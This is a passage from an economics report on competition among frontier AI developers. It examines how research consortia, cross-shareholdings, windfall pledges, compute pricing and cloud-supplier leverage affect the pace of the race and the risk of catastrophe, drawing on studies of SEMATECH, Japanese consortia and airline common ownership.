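Evidence on how firms change their budgets comes from research consortia in other industries. Fourteen American chip makers founded SEMATECH in 1987 to improve semiconductor manufacturing technology. Its budget was about $200 million a year, and the Department of Defense paid almost half. Members had to contribute 1% of their chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million, and they sent staff to a shared laboratory in Texas. They could still do as much research of their own as they liked.

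Irwin and Klenow (1996), in *High-tech R&D subsidies*, asked whether SEMATECH's members ended up spending more or less on R&D. Total spending should rise if SEMATECH mainly committed them to research that would otherwise leak to rivals, and fall if it mainly saved them from repeating each other's work.

Irwin and Klenow compared research spending at 71 companies, six of them SEMATECH members, between 1970 and 1993. Members' research spending rose from an average of 10.5% of sales before 1988 to 11.4% afterwards, but the average for non-members rose much more, from 7.4% to 11.3%. After allowing for each company's usual spending, its spending the year before, its age and industry-wide changes, they estimated that membership lowered research spending by about 1.4% of sales. This was roughly $300 million a year, or 9% of all research spending by the companies in the sample.

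This comparison can't show whether members spent less or SEMATECH led non-members to spend more. Membership was also voluntary, and firms that expected to save money may have been more likely to join.

Flamm and Wang later found serious mistakes in the study. The results for research as a share of sales and as a share of assets were swapped in the published table. When they corrected this and reran the analysis, one estimate for the full period showed almost no effect on research as a share of sales. The other, which gave larger companies more weight, still showed a fall of 1.5 percentage points. They also found that 12 of the 71 companies had no direct part in making semiconductors.

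They added 46 companies and extended the data to 1998. Most of their estimates still pointed to somewhat lower spending by members, but the size of the effect varied a lot depending on the companies included and the method used. Many estimates were too uncertain to rule out zero effect.

Flamm and Wang also disagreed with Irwin and Klenow about what lower spending would mean. Irwin and Klenow had taken it as a sign that members were sharing results, but joint budgeting also lowers spending when little research leaks. Sharing can also raise spending. Suppose two companies must each finish three preliminary projects before starting a project of their own, and the total cost is too high for either. If they split the preliminary work, both may decide to go ahead, and research spending rises.

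The members seem to have found SEMATECH useful. When the government subsidy ended in 1996, they kept funding it and paid more than before.

### What happened in Japan

*Japanese Research Consortia* (Branstetter and Sakakibara, 1997) found that Japanese companies that often took part in government-sponsored consortia spent more on research and got more out of it. Part of the gain came from knowledge that spread between members.

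Branstetter and Sakakibara's later study, *When Do Research Consortia Work Well and Why?*, measured results instead of spending. It compared members of about 145 consortia with similar companies that had not joined, counting patents in the technologies the consortia had targeted. In the strictest comparison, which allowed for lasting differences between companies and projects, membership raised patenting by about 5%. Less strict comparisons gave much larger effects.

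Consortia did better when they focused on basic research and when their members worked on similar technologies, where Branstetter and Sakakibara expected more knowledge to spread. They did somewhat worse when members sold competing products, though the evidence for this was weaker. AI developers have similar technology, which should help, but they also compete directly for customers.

The timing of the patents suggests that members held some discoveries back. The advantage of membership shrank four to eight years after a consortium began, when many were ending, and then grew again. In many consortia, any patents that came directly from the research had to belong to the consortium, so a company could gain by waiting to apply until the project ended. Branstetter and Sakakibara suspect that companies did this, although members may also have needed time to develop the ideas in their own laboratories.

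Whether members of a consortium spend more or less on research may depend on whether they are sharing skills or costs, a distinction Sakakibara drew in her study of 237 Japanese consortia that began between 1959 and 1992. Companies with similar abilities mostly want to avoid paying for the same work twice. Companies with different abilities can learn from each other, and they may spend more on their own research to use what they learn. SEMATECH's members were all American chip makers, so cost-sharing would fit their lower spending. Subsidies and other differences between Japan and the United States could also explain part of the contrast.

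An AI safety consortium would probably be closer to SEMATECH, because the leading developers have similar skills and would otherwise repeat many of the same tests. Each might spend less on safety and still learn as much. But they could move the freed researchers and computers into capability research, which would speed up the race. Compulsory dues like SEMATECH's would stop members from leaving the common work to others, but not from shifting resources this way. To prevent that, members would also have to agree on how much safety research each does on its own.

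## Does owning part of a rival weaken the incentive to race?

Research partners can still gain by taking each other's customers. An equity stake reduces that gain because a firm that owns part of a rival gets part of the rival's profits, and so bears part of the loss when it takes the rival's business. This gives the owner a reason to compete less hard, even without any agreement between the two firms.

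In *The competitive effects of partial equity interests and joint ventures*, Reynolds and Snapp (1986) added such holdings to a standard model in which firms choose how much to produce. Suppose two firms have no costs and the price is 100 minus their total output. The table compares three ownership arrangements. Profits exclude what each firm earns on its shares in the other.

| Shareholding | Firm 1 sells | Firm 2 sells | Price | Firm 1's profit | Firm 2's profit |
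|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 1,111 | 1,111 |
| Firm 1 owns 14% of firm 2 | 30.1 | 35.0 | 35.0 | 1,051 | 1,223 |
| Each owns 14% of the other | 31.8 | 31.8 | 36.3 | 1,156 | 1,156 |

When only firm 1 holds shares in firm 2, firm 1 sells less and firm 2 sells more, which offsets part of the price increase. When both hold shares in each other, both sell less. Customers pay more in either case. In an AI race, slower competition might be worth the higher prices, but that depends on which developer slows down and how the others respond.

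### A claim on profits or control over decisions

*Competitive Effects of Partial Ownership* (Salop and O'Brien, 2000) distinguishes a shareholder's financial interest, which is a claim on the firm's profits, from corporate control, which is the power to influence the firm's decisions. A financial interest in a rival gives the investor a reason to compete less aggressively against it, while control lets the investor make the rival compete less aggressively against the investor.

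Amazon and Google each own roughly 14% of Anthropic, without voting rights. On this theory, the stakes should affect how hard the two companies push their own models, but they give Anthropic no reason to change its pace.

### Swapping shares in Gan's race

Gan's model has no shareholdings, but we can add them and repeat his steps. Suppose N developers are tied, and the owners who run each one swap a fraction σ of their shares for equal stakes in the others. With three developers and σ = 14%, each group of owners keeps 86% of its own developer and gets 7% of each rival. The swapped shares give them no say in their rivals' decisions. If one developer arrives a month sooner, its owners lose in one way and gain in two.

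1. The extra hazard costs them V/N, where V is the cut in cumulative hazard from a month of delay by everyone. This is the same as without the swap, because a catastrophe destroys the value of every developer.
2. Their own developer's reward comes sooner. They keep only 1 − σ of it, so this is worth (1 − σ)r, where r is the monthly discount rate.
3. Their developer's better odds of winning are worth κπ(N − 1)/N, of which they keep 1 − σ. Here κ measures how much a head start counts, and π is the prize's share of everything the developers stand to gain. The rivals lose the same amount between them, and the owners bear part of that loss, σκπ/N, through their new shares.

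Setting the cost equal to the gains and multiplying by N gives the new racing hurdle:

V = Nr(1 − σ) + κπ[(N − 1) − σN].

The table uses Gan's values of 0.25% for r and 3.75% for κπ. The middle rows interpolate between outcomes he published for other hurdles.

| Fraction swapped | Hurdle per month | Research share | Takeoff period | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.25% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
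| 14% | 6.6% | about 22% | about 23 months | about 64% |
| One third | 4.25% | about 7% | about 30 months | about 47% |
| Two thirds | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

If each group swaps two thirds of its shares, it owns a third of each of the three developers and has no reason to care which one wins. The hurdle is then the same as under a common rule, although three separate managements still set the pace. Swapping one third does about as well as the best rule that delays arrival by no more than 12 months.

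Votes would make the same holdings more powerful. López and Vives (2016), in *Overlapping Ownership, R&D Spillovers, and Antitrust Policy*, calculated how much weight a firm's manager puts on a rival's profits under different kinds of ownership. If the manager's own firm has a weight of 1 and the stake in each rival is 7%, their formulas give these weights for three firms:

| Who holds the 7% stakes | Weight on each rival's profits | Hurdle in Gan's race |
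|---|---|---|
| The companies themselves, without votes | 0.075 | 6.7% |
| The companies' owners, without influence over rivals | 0.081 | 6.6% |
| The companies' owners, with influence in proportion to their shares | 0.167 | 5.2% |

The second row shows the swap above. In the last row, each manager also listens to shareholders whose main investment is in a rival, which doubles the weight.

### A stake in only one direction

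Amazon and Google have not swapped shares with Anthropic, which has no known stake in either of them. If one of N level developers owns a fraction σ of another, its own hurdle becomes

[Nr + κπ(N − 1 − σ)]/(1 + σ).

A developer that owns part of a rival loses a little when it takes the prize from that rival. It also has more to lose in a catastrophe, which is why the formula divides by 1 + σ. With three developers and a 14% stake, the holder's hurdle falls to about 6.8%, while the other two stay at 8.25%. The partly owned rival still maximises its own value, and sharing the proceeds with another investor doesn't change which pace is best.

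The holder therefore slows down alone. If both rivals keep their research share at 50%, the holder does best with a research share of about 20%, which lowers the risk from 75% to about 71%. The rivals would probably slow very little. When Gan held one developer's research share at 10%, the other two lowered theirs only from 50% to 46%. The holder also has little motive to slow down, because going from 50% to 20% raises its expected payoff by only a little over 1%. Pressure from a chief executive who wants the best model could easily outweigh that gain.

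Amazon also owns about 5% of OpenAI. In the model, a shareholder with 14% of one rival and 5% of the other has a hurdle of about 6.3%, which is still 25 times the hurdle under a common rule.

These calculations assume that the investor's laboratory and its rival are equally advanced and equally valuable. If the rival were worth five times as much as the investor's laboratory, a 14% stake in it would matter to the investor about as much as a 70% stake in a rival of equal value. A large stake in a leader could then remove much of a smaller laboratory's reason to race. But if the smaller laboratory is far behind, its pace matters less to the leaders, and slowing it may not make the race much safer. The pace of a laboratory that is nearly level matters more, but that laboratory probably has more to gain from winning.

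The model also leaves out the investor's other businesses. Amazon and Google are Anthropic's suppliers and resellers, so they can profit from a faster Anthropic in ways that an ordinary shareholder can't.

Control combined with a small financial interest would have a much stronger effect. Suppose an investor owned all of its own laboratory and 14% of a rival, but made the rival's decisions. The same steps give a hurdle of −2.3% for the rival. The investor would want to delay the rival even if the delay made a catastrophe somewhat more likely, because it would gain more from winning the prize than it would lose on its shares. Anthropic's non-voting shares protect its independence and also keep its investors from slowing it down in this way.

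### Paying for a rival's speed

When an investor buys new shares in a developer, as Amazon and Google did for much of their holding in Anthropic, the developer can spend the money on computers. The developer gets no money if the investor buys existing shares from another shareholder.

As with the two-member research pool, doubling one developer's computers in Gan's model cuts its takeoff period to 14.4 months at a research share of 50%. Its safety research doesn't speed up, because that depends on the share of computers used for safety, not their number. If the holder of the 14% stake slows to a research share of 20% but its investment doubles the rival's computing power, the risk rises from 71% back to about 74%, almost the level without the stake. Any further increase in the rival's computing power could make the race more dangerous than it would be with no stake.

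How much the investment speeds up the rival depends on whether the rival could have raised the money elsewhere. If other investors would have provided it on the same terms, the stake changes who profits but doesn't make the rival any faster. If only a large cloud company was willing to pay, the alliance caused the extra speed.

A company that doubts its own laboratory will win may also buy part of a rival as a hedge. Its shareholders then have less to lose from defeat, which is the effect in the formula. But if the pay, budgets and reputations of the people who run the laboratory depend on beating every rival, the parent company's investment gives them no reason to slow down.

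Owning shares in a rival might even encourage recklessness if an accident harmed only the developer that caused it, as in the main version of the race that Han and his co-authors modelled. The investor could take more risks with its own laboratory because it could still profit from the rival after an accident. In the races that Armstrong and Gan modelled, a catastrophe destroys the rival's value too, so the shares offer no such protection.

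### What stakes do to research

López and Vives asked whether shareholdings affect research in an ordinary market the same way joint budgets do. Joint budgets leave firms competing on sales, but a stake in a rival makes the owner less aggressive in everything it does. The owner has a reason to sell less, which makes cost-cutting research less useful, but it also has a reason to do more research if some of the benefit spills over to the firms it partly owns.

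In their main model, firms choose research and output at the same time. With n equal firms and linear demand, larger stakes raise research only if the spillover β is above 1/(1 + n), which is one third for two firms and one quarter for three. The threshold for joint budgets was one half, but in that model firms chose research before output and could use it to push a rival into selling less.

The earlier example of two firms that cut their costs shows how owning part of a rival affects customers. In the version where the firms choose research and output together, each now buys a silent 14% stake in the other.

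| Spillover | Change in each firm's cost-cutting research | Change in output |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −2% | −5% |
| 0.8 | +7% | −3% |

Customers get less in both cases, even though high spillovers lead to more research. López and Vives found that output also rises when spillovers are high enough and research is effective enough. In this example, output would rise only with more than four firms. López and Vives expect such benefits mainly in industries with many competitors, but only a few companies develop the most advanced AI.

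As with joint budgets, the spillover threshold matters less when developers compete for a fixed prize. A stake in the rival gives its owner a reason to do less capability research at any spillover below 1, and more safety research even if no findings leak. Neither effect requires the firms to agree on which projects count as safety, which was a problem with joint budgets. But someone at the top of the investing company does have to take the stake into account.

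### Airlines with the same shareholders

The best-known evidence on whether firms do this comes from common ownership, in which the same investors own parts of several competitors. He and Huang found that the share of American public companies with a large institutional investor that also held a large block of another company in the same industry rose from under 10% in 1980 to about 60% in 2010.

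Azar, Schmalz and Tecu (2017), in *Anti-Competitive Effects of Common Ownership*, studied American airlines because fares and passenger numbers are public for every route. On each route, they measured how much the competing airlines' shareholders overlapped and compared changes in that overlap with changes in ticket prices. They estimated that fares on the average route were 3% to 7% higher than if the airlines had had separate owners. For comparison, the industry's average net profit margin in 2015 was 4%.

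Passenger numbers fell where common ownership rose. If rising demand had both attracted investors and pushed up fares, passenger numbers should have risen instead.

A second test used BlackRock's 2009 takeover of Barclays Global Investors, a competing fund manager. The takeover combined the two firms' airline shares, which increased common ownership on some routes more than on others. Airline shares were a small part of both portfolios, so expected changes in fares are unlikely to have motivated the deal. Fares rose more on the routes where common ownership rose more. The estimates implied that common ownership as a whole made tickets 10% to 12% more expensive, while the takeover added about half a percent.

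Other economists questioned both the statistics and the theory. Tecu (2021) answered them in a review, *“Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership” at Seven Years*. She was one of the three original researchers, so she is an interested party.

Several critics pointed out that shareholders formally lose control of an airline in bankruptcy. When they set shareholder control to zero for those periods, the link between common ownership and fares was no longer statistically significant. Tecu replied that the result became stronger when she and her colleagues left the bankruptcies out, and that setting control to zero creates large artificial swings in the ownership measure. Dennis, Gerardi and Schenone showed that the link also lost significance when they counted shares reported as non-voting as voting shares. Tecu saw no reason to think this made the data more accurate.

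A more serious problem is that the measure of common ownership depends partly on each airline's market share. Market shares and fares influence each other, so the measure could be correlated with fares even if ownership had no effect on them. Tecu acknowledged that the original study only partly addressed this.

O'Brien (2019), in *The Competitive Effects of Common Ownership*, argued that the empirical work is too loosely connected to economic theory, and that economists don't yet know how ownership turns into control. A fund manager doesn't set fares, and few shareholders would discuss a particular route with an airline. Tecu suggested that owners could still influence competition by, for example, electing directors, urging companies to be disciplined about expansion, or tolerating executive pay that depends little on performance. Owners may also simply not push managers to compete.

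The effect also seems to depend on who the owner is. *Revisiting the Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership* reports that common ownership by the three largest index fund managers, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, was associated with lower fares, while common ownership by other shareholders was associated with higher ones. This may be because the three also own shares in many industries that benefit from cheap travel. An investor that owns shares in both AI developers and businesses that use their models might similarly prefer fast and cheap AI.

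The airline dispute applies most directly to Nvidia, which owns small parts of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX but doesn't run any of them. It applies only partly to Google's stake in Anthropic, because Google controls Gemini and doesn't need to influence another company.

*The Product Market Impact of Minority Stake Acquisitions* studies firms that bought minority stakes in rivals, which is closer to Google's position. Prices and industry profits rose afterwards, particularly where new competitors could not easily enter. When firms announced such purchases, other competitors' share prices rose and customers' share prices fell, which suggests that investors expected weaker competition.

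All of this concerns prices, and a firm could raise prices without slowing its research. There is less direct evidence on innovation. López and Vives describe a study by He and Huang of American public companies from 1980 to 2014. Companies with common owners produced more patents per dollar of research spending and gained market share, and common ownership made joint ventures and coordinated research easier. This suggests that shared owners could speed up AI developers by helping them cooperate. Gutiérrez and Philippon, however, found that private investment had been too low since the early 2000s, and traced this partly to industries with more concentration and more common ownership. Their finding concerns investment in buildings and equipment, which AI developers need as well as research.

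When the European Commission reviewed the merger of the chemical companies Dow and DuPont in 2017, it concluded that having shareholders in common probably weakened competition between firms to innovate in crop protection. None of these studies measured how firms respond when moving faster endangers everyone.

### Pledging the prize in advance

Developers could also share the winner's profits without buying shares. One way is the windfall clause, a promise to donate part of the prize. O'Keefe and colleagues proposed it in 2020 for extremely large AI profits. Bova and colleagues later added it to the Armstrong race and asked when firms would want to sign.

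As before, d measures how poor a substitute the donation is for the money, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the teams sign before they know who is ahead and pledge the entire prize, none has a reason to cut safety. Each is then sure to get 1 − d, and they all gain if this exceeds their expected payoff from racing. With three teams, an enmity of 1 and capabilities between 0 and 1 that everyone will learn before choosing a safety level, the race has a 75% risk of disaster, so each team's expected payoff is 0.083. All three would pledge everything as long as a donated dollar was worth more than about eight cents to them. In a safer race, their expected payoff would be higher, so a donated dollar would have to be worth more to them.

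Once everyone knows who is ahead, the leader may want a smaller pledge. Suppose its lead would make it choose a safety level of s without a clause. The smallest pledge that leads to full safety is then

τ = (1 − s)/(1 − ds),

and the leader gains from it if d is below 1/(1 + s). In the earlier example, where capabilities were 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5, the leader chose a safety level of 0.3. If d = 0.4, a pledge of 80% brings it to full safety and raises its expected payoff from 0.3 to 0.68. It gives away most of the prize, but without the clause it would usually have had no prize to keep.

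A pledge also lowers the risk in Gan's race. If three developers pledge half the commercial prize and d = 0.4, repeating his steps gives a hurdle of about 3.9% and a risk of roughly 44% instead of 75%. The developers race for a smaller private reward, and the prospect of the donation gives them another reason to avoid a catastrophe. They still ignore most of the hazard they create for one another, so they go much faster than they would under a common rule.

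The most serious objection is that the winner may not pay, and rivals who doubt the promise of payment will race as if it didn't exist. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a company controlling a uniquely powerful AI might be able to disrupt the legal proceedings against it. Their results show that firms prefer having the clause to having none during the race, but this doesn't guarantee that the winner will pay afterward.

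A leader that is far enough ahead to choose full safety anyway has nothing to gain from signing the clause and would lose part of its prize. Its refusal would do little harm while its lead lasted. A close follower's refusal would do more harm, because in this model the clause takes effect only if every competitor signs. The calculation also assumes that a company can divide the prize and give it away. A developer that wants to be first for power or prestige would still have a reason to race after pledging all its profits.

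### Selling shares to the world

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposed that people and governments around the world should be able to buy shares in the companies developing AGI. Governments would regulate the companies and promise not to seize them. Bostrom presented one version with a single leading company and another with several, without choosing between them. He noted that the second is close to how the industry already works.

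His main aims are to spread the benefits and give powerful people a reason to respect the company's property rights. He also suggests that countries with a share in the first AGI may be less willing to enter a risky race for it. He mentions a 20% limit for any one country as an illustration.

In the two-developer game from the start of this reference, a one-way stake of 20% leaves both developers racing, whereas a swap of 20% stakes made mutual care an equilibrium. Suppose a country owns 20% of company A and has its own project, B. If A is careful, the country gets 6 whether it is hasty or careful (care earns it 5 from its own project and a fifth of A's 5), so the stake only removes its reason to hurry. But A still prefers haste, which gives it 6 instead of 5 before it pays its shareholders. Once A hurries, the country gets 3.6 by hurrying too and only 1.2 by being careful.

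Stakes in both directions might work better, but countries don't compete only for profits. A government that fears military domination by a rival may not accept dividends as compensation. It would also have to believe that the host country would keep paying them in a crisis. Bostrom suggests laws, treaties and data centres in several countries to deter seizure. These could reassure investors about their property, but would not give a government much say over how the host country used the AI.

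In the version with several companies, competition continues. Bostrom acknowledges that if one company holds back a harmful product, another may sell it. Opening each company to investors everywhere could also give all of them more money for computers. In the version with one company, the host government could subsidise it, let it buy its competitors and restrict their access to chips. Any slowdown would then come mostly from removing rivals, as in a merger, and only partly from foreign-owned shares.

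## What changes when rivals depend on the same chips and clouds?

Chip makers and cloud companies that supply several leading developers can change the race without owning a stake in any of them. Their prices influence how much computing developers buy and how they divide it between safety and speed. Suppliers earn more when they sell more, so they may want a faster race. Long contracts oblige developers to pay for computing even while they delay a product. A supplier that several rivals need could also demand more caution from all of them.

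### The price of computing

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, asked whether more expensive computing makes a race safer. In their model, each developer buys computing power and uses X_p units of it for performance and X_s units for safety. Its performance is

p = B·X_p^β,

and its safety is

s = A·X_s^α / p^θ.

Here A and B are constants, and α and β measure how strongly safety and performance respond to extra computing. The parameter θ measures how much harder a system becomes to make safe as it grows more powerful. A developer's chance of winning is its share of everyone's total performance, and its chance of not causing a disaster is s/(1 + s). In the main version, the losers can cause a disaster too.

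Suppose a developer doubles its computing for both safety and performance. The extra safety work multiplies s by 2^α, but the extra performance divides it by 2^(θβ), so the system becomes less safe if θβ is greater than α. Jensen and colleagues found that the same condition applies to a whole race among identical developers, where a higher price makes a disaster less likely if and only if θ is greater than α/β.

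The table shows solutions to their equations for two identical developers with α = β = 0.5, so the threshold for θ is 1. Each developer loses half the value of the prize in a disaster, and we choose A and B so that the risk starts at 19%.

| θ | Risk at the original price | Risk at a tenth of the price |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 19% | 13% |
| 1 | 19% | 19% |
| 1.5 | 19% | 23% |

These changes are small for such a large price cut because developers adjust how much of their computing goes to safety. When θ is 1.5, they raise that share from 50% to 63%, which offsets part of the extra danger. When θ is 0.5, they lower it from 33% to 24%.

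Nobody knows the value of θ for the systems that worry people most. Jensen and colleagues cite an experiment in which language models, as they grew, became more helpful and more harmless at similar rates, which would favour cheap computing. But teaching a chatbot to refuse harmful requests may be much easier than controlling a system more capable than its developers. The effect of extra resources here depends on the technology, whereas in the fixed-pool race of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues it depended on the number of firms.

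Suppliers can also charge different developers different prices. In the Jensen model, a large enough discount for one developer brings the risk of disaster close to zero, because its rivals can't keep up and it can spend heavily on safety. But a smaller discount can make the race more dangerous. With a 50% discount and a high θ, the race was safest when no developer got the discount.

Subsidising the more cautious developer doesn't reliably make the race safer either. If only the winner can cause a disaster, subsidising a developer that believes safety is hard helps when its rival believes safety is far easier. If their beliefs are closer, the subsidy can backfire by pushing the less cautious rival to cut corners. Jensen and colleagues checked these results by solving the game for many sets of numbers, but did not prove them. They also assumed the prize was fixed. If a stronger AI is worth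 more, even a developer with no serious rivals has some reason to hurry.

*Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a US Federal Trade Commission staff report, examines Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. It reports that some of the developers' discounts were much larger than certain publicly advertised ones, though the staff could not compare them with discounts that other customers had negotiated privately. If each cloud company gives its own partner a discount, the result is closer to a general price cut than to a subsidy for one developer.

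### What a supplier gains from a faster race

Competition may lead developers to buy more from a supplier that charges for use, which raises the supplier's revenue. In *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation*, Qian, Mehra and Liu (2025) modelled a company that provides two competing firms with an AI model and the computing to adapt it. In their model, policies that make the firms compete harder on quality raise the supplier's profit and lower the firms' profits. The paper is about benefits to consumers and doesn't model catastrophe, but a race to build the best AI is also competition on quality. A chip maker could similarly gain from a race that leaves the developers worse off.

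A catastrophe would end a shared supplier's sales too. Suppose one supplier serves all three developers in Gan's race. If the race ends safely, the supplier will make a profit of 160 from future sales and its shares in the developers will be worth 40, for a total of 200. Finishing a month sooner adds 5 to its profit from sales. Receiving the 200 a month earlier is worth another 0.5 at Gan's discount rate of 0.25% a month.

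At full speed, however, finishing a month sooner adds 0.0825 to the cumulative hazard. This costs the supplier about 8.25% of its 200, or 16.5, which is three times what it gains. It would therefore prefer a slower race. Its ideal pace is the one at which

V = r + g/W,

where V is the cut in hazard from a month of delay, r is the discount rate, g is the extra sales profit from finishing a month sooner and W is everything the supplier would lose in a catastrophe. Here the right-hand side is 2.75%, compared with a racing hurdle of 8.25% for the developers. At the supplier's ideal pace, the takeoff would last about 37 months and the risk would be 33% instead of 75%.

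The supplier's shares make it more patient, because they add to what it could lose. Without them, its hurdle would be 3.4%. Even with shares in every developer, it wants a faster race than the common rule, whose hurdle is 0.25%. It would want to go as fast as the developers do only if each month saved brought in an extra 16. That could happen if most of its profits came during the race, or if it expected other suppliers to take its customers afterwards, since W would then be small.

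A supplier with competitors has less reason to be patient. Suppose a cloud company has the same figures but serves only one of the three developers. If its customer alone finishes a month sooner, the hazard rises by only a third as much, and the cloud company loses 5.5. This equals its gain, so it has no reason to hold its customer back even at full speed. If its customer's victory would also bring it business from other clouds, it would want the customer to go even faster, and the suppliers would then be competing as well as the developers.

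Suppliers gain less from a faster race while they are short of computing capacity. The FTC report quotes Microsoft and Amazon saying in 2024 that demand for AI computing exceeded what they could provide. A supplier that has sold all its capacity can raise its prices or ask for longer contracts, but it can't immediately sell more.

A slower race also need not reduce chip sales, because developers can move computers from one use to another. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) compares taking extra computing for safety research from customers with taking it from capability research. In the main example, one developer starts with the same division of computing as in Gan's race model. Moving computing from customers to safety, mostly early in the takeoff, cuts the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 51% without delaying any new capability. The developer uses as many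 computers as before, so a chip maker loses no sales.

Cloud companies that resell a developer's models might still object, because they would lose fees if customers used the models less. If the computing power came from capability research instead, customers would keep their current service but wait longer for better models.

Gan finds that the better source of computing depends partly on what happens when capability research ends. If customers can immediately use the computers it no longer needs, each month of delay deprives them of a lot of computing, so customers should give up computing first. If they can't, or if capability research starts with more than about 64% of the computing, research should give some up too. Anthropic's accounts imply that at least 73% of its spending on computing in the first half of 2026 went on something other than paying customers. That figure includes free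 users and internal work, so capability research's share could be below 64%. These calculations are for a regulator that wants to reduce risk with the least harm to customers, and they don't show what a developer would choose.

### Paying for computers during a delay

Suppose a developer can release a new model now or test it for another month. The model would bring in 10 a month and need computing that costs 6. If the developer pays only for what it uses, a month's delay costs it 4, because it loses 10 in revenue and saves 6. If it has promised to pay the 6 whether or not it uses the computers, the delay costs it 10.

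A disaster would cost the developer 200. With no commitment, it waits if another month of testing lowers the probability of disaster by more than 2 percentage points. With the commitment, it waits only if testing lowers that probability by more than 5 points. In general, it waits when

δL > R − c + F − u.

On the left, δ is the reduction in the probability of disaster and L is the loss a disaster would cause. On the right, R is the month's revenue, c is the cost of the computing the model would use, F is the part of that cost the developer must pay even if it waits, and u is what it can earn or save by using the idle computers for something else. The commitment favours release only because the developer can no longer save F by waiting. A debt it owes in either case would not affect this choice.

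Much depends on u. If the idle computers could do other work worth 3, the net loss from delay would be 7, and the developer would wait if doing so cut risk by more than 3.5 points. According to Gan, Anthropic describes its computers as "a single, fungible pool" that it can move between research, customers and internal work. It could use idle computers to run an older model or more safety tests. But Anthropic has warned investors that some leased equipment might not suit its later needs. If a developer used the spare computers for capability research, delaying one model could bring the next one sooner.

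Purchase commitments also work like a price cut. Until a developer has used all the computing it promised to buy, using more costs it nothing extra, so it has a reason to use the full amount. In the Jensen model, this makes the race more dangerous if θ is high and safer if θ is low.

A developer with bills as large as Anthropic's could run out of money during a delay. If another month of testing raises the probability of bankruptcy by 2 percentage points and the company is worth 300, the expected cost of delay rises by 6. With the full commitment and no other use for the computers, the developer would then wait only if doing so cut the risk by more than 8 points.

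Debt can also reduce what a developer loses in a catastrophe, which would wipe out the debt along with the business. Suppose all three developers in Gan's race owe half the value of their ordinary businesses when the race ends. The prize is then two thirds of what they stand to gain, up from half, and the racing hurdle rises from 8.25% to 10.75%. They race at the maximum research share of 95%, and the risk is 81% instead of 75%.

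Developers can still delay releases despite their spending commitments. Gan notes that Anthropic told investors it had delayed releases and limited early access to some models so that its safety measures could keep up. But nobody has measured how often developers' bills have led them to release sooner. The FTC staff suggested that developers may have accepted longer spending commitments than they wanted because these came in a package with investment and computers. A supplier that offers both investment and computers may therefore unintentionally add to the pressure to release quickly.

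### What suppliers can see

Suppliers could reduce that pressure by setting conditions, but they would have to know what developers were doing. Gan notes that cloud companies can tell whether a customer is training a model or running one for users. Telling safety research from capability research is much harder. Anthropic estimated that about 6% of its research computing went to safety, but the estimate relied on approximate labels for a single week. A cloud company could probably detect a very large training run but would struggle to check a promise about how much safety research a developer does.

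Besides usage data, the partnerships in the FTC study gave cloud companies access to details of the developers' models, training methods, revenue and customer numbers, though the access varied by partnership. At least one partnership let the companies place staff in each other's teams, and one company called these employees "the primary vehicle" for passing on technical knowledge. At least one cloud company planned to train its own models on its partner's outputs. The published report does not identify which company did what.

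This access could help a supplier spot dangerous work, but it could also help the supplier's own AI laboratory catch up. Suppose a cloud company's laboratory is second in the Armstrong race, with known capabilities and an enmity of 1. If it learns enough to narrow the lead from 0.3 to 0.2, the risk of disaster rises from 70% to 80%. The FTC staff did not decide whether the sharing broke the law or harmed competition.

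### When a developer can change supplier

A supplier has little power over a developer that can easily go elsewhere. For years, Microsoft was the only company allowed to supply OpenAI's computing, and the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) investigated how much power it had over OpenAI. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) concluded that Microsoft did not control OpenAI, but that supplying OpenAI's computing gave it "a high degree of influence". The arrangement had limited how OpenAI could sell its models and work with companies that used other clouds.

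In January 2025, Microsoft began allowing OpenAI to buy new computing capacity elsewhere if Microsoft declined to provide it, but the service that lets other companies build on OpenAI's models still had to run on Microsoft's cloud. The CMA treated the fact that OpenAI had found other suppliers and investors as evidence of its independence. It also found that Microsoft had used its influence to align OpenAI's plans with its own commercial aims. Microsoft would be using that influence in a new way if it imposed a safety condition on OpenAI.

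Exclusivity is only one obstacle to changing suppliers. The FTC staff found signs that OpenAI was still moving its work to Microsoft's cloud 17 months after the companies' partnership began in 2019. The takeoff in Gan's race lasts 18 months, so a developer that took that long to move would have almost no time left to use its new computers. Developers may also have to rewrite software to change chips, since Nvidia's CUDA platform works only with Nvidia chips and Amazon's Neuron only with Amazon's. Spending commitments and charges for moving data out make leaving a cloud expensive.

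A supplier may lose less money by cutting off a developer if it can resell the computers or use them itself. One cloud company in the FTC study expected to do this with the computers it had built for its partner if the partner couldn't pay. When computers are scarce, having this option makes a supplier's threat to withdraw them more believable. The threat is weaker if the supplier depends on one customer, as SpaceX does on Anthropic for about a third of its revenue.

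Developers can protect themselves by using several suppliers. Suppose a developer in Gan's race gets a quarter of its computers from one cloud company, and that company withdraws them. If the developer's research share stays at 50%, the takeoff lasts 19.7 months instead of 18, and its chance of winning falls from 33% to 31%. It might well accept this loss rather than a safety condition that would delay it for longer. Developers would find it harder to avoid depending on a chip maker that supplies all the clouds.

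To slow the race, even a supplier that nobody could leave would have to limit how much computing goes into capability research, because rationing computers wouldn't be enough. If it halved the computing of all three developers in Gan's race, they would raise the share they use for research from 50% to the limit of 95%. The takeoff would last 18.3 months, barely longer than before, and customers would bear almost the whole cut. Real developers need customers and wouldn't go that far, but they could still protect research by giving customers less computing.

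### Would a supplier demand more safety?

The supplier that served all three developers in the earlier example had good reason to slow them down. But much of the benefit would go to other people, so the supplier would do less than would be best for everyone unless someone paid it to do more.

In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) found a similar problem with ordinary accidents, such as a chatbot giving bad legal advice. In his model, a company provides an AI model to several competing firms. Accidents cost the firms money but do not directly harm the provider. If the provider makes the model safer, all the firms save money, and the provider gets part of the savings through the fees it negotiates with them. Suppose the safety work costs 6 and saves the firms 10. If the provider can recover only half of the savings, it loses 1, so it won't do the work.

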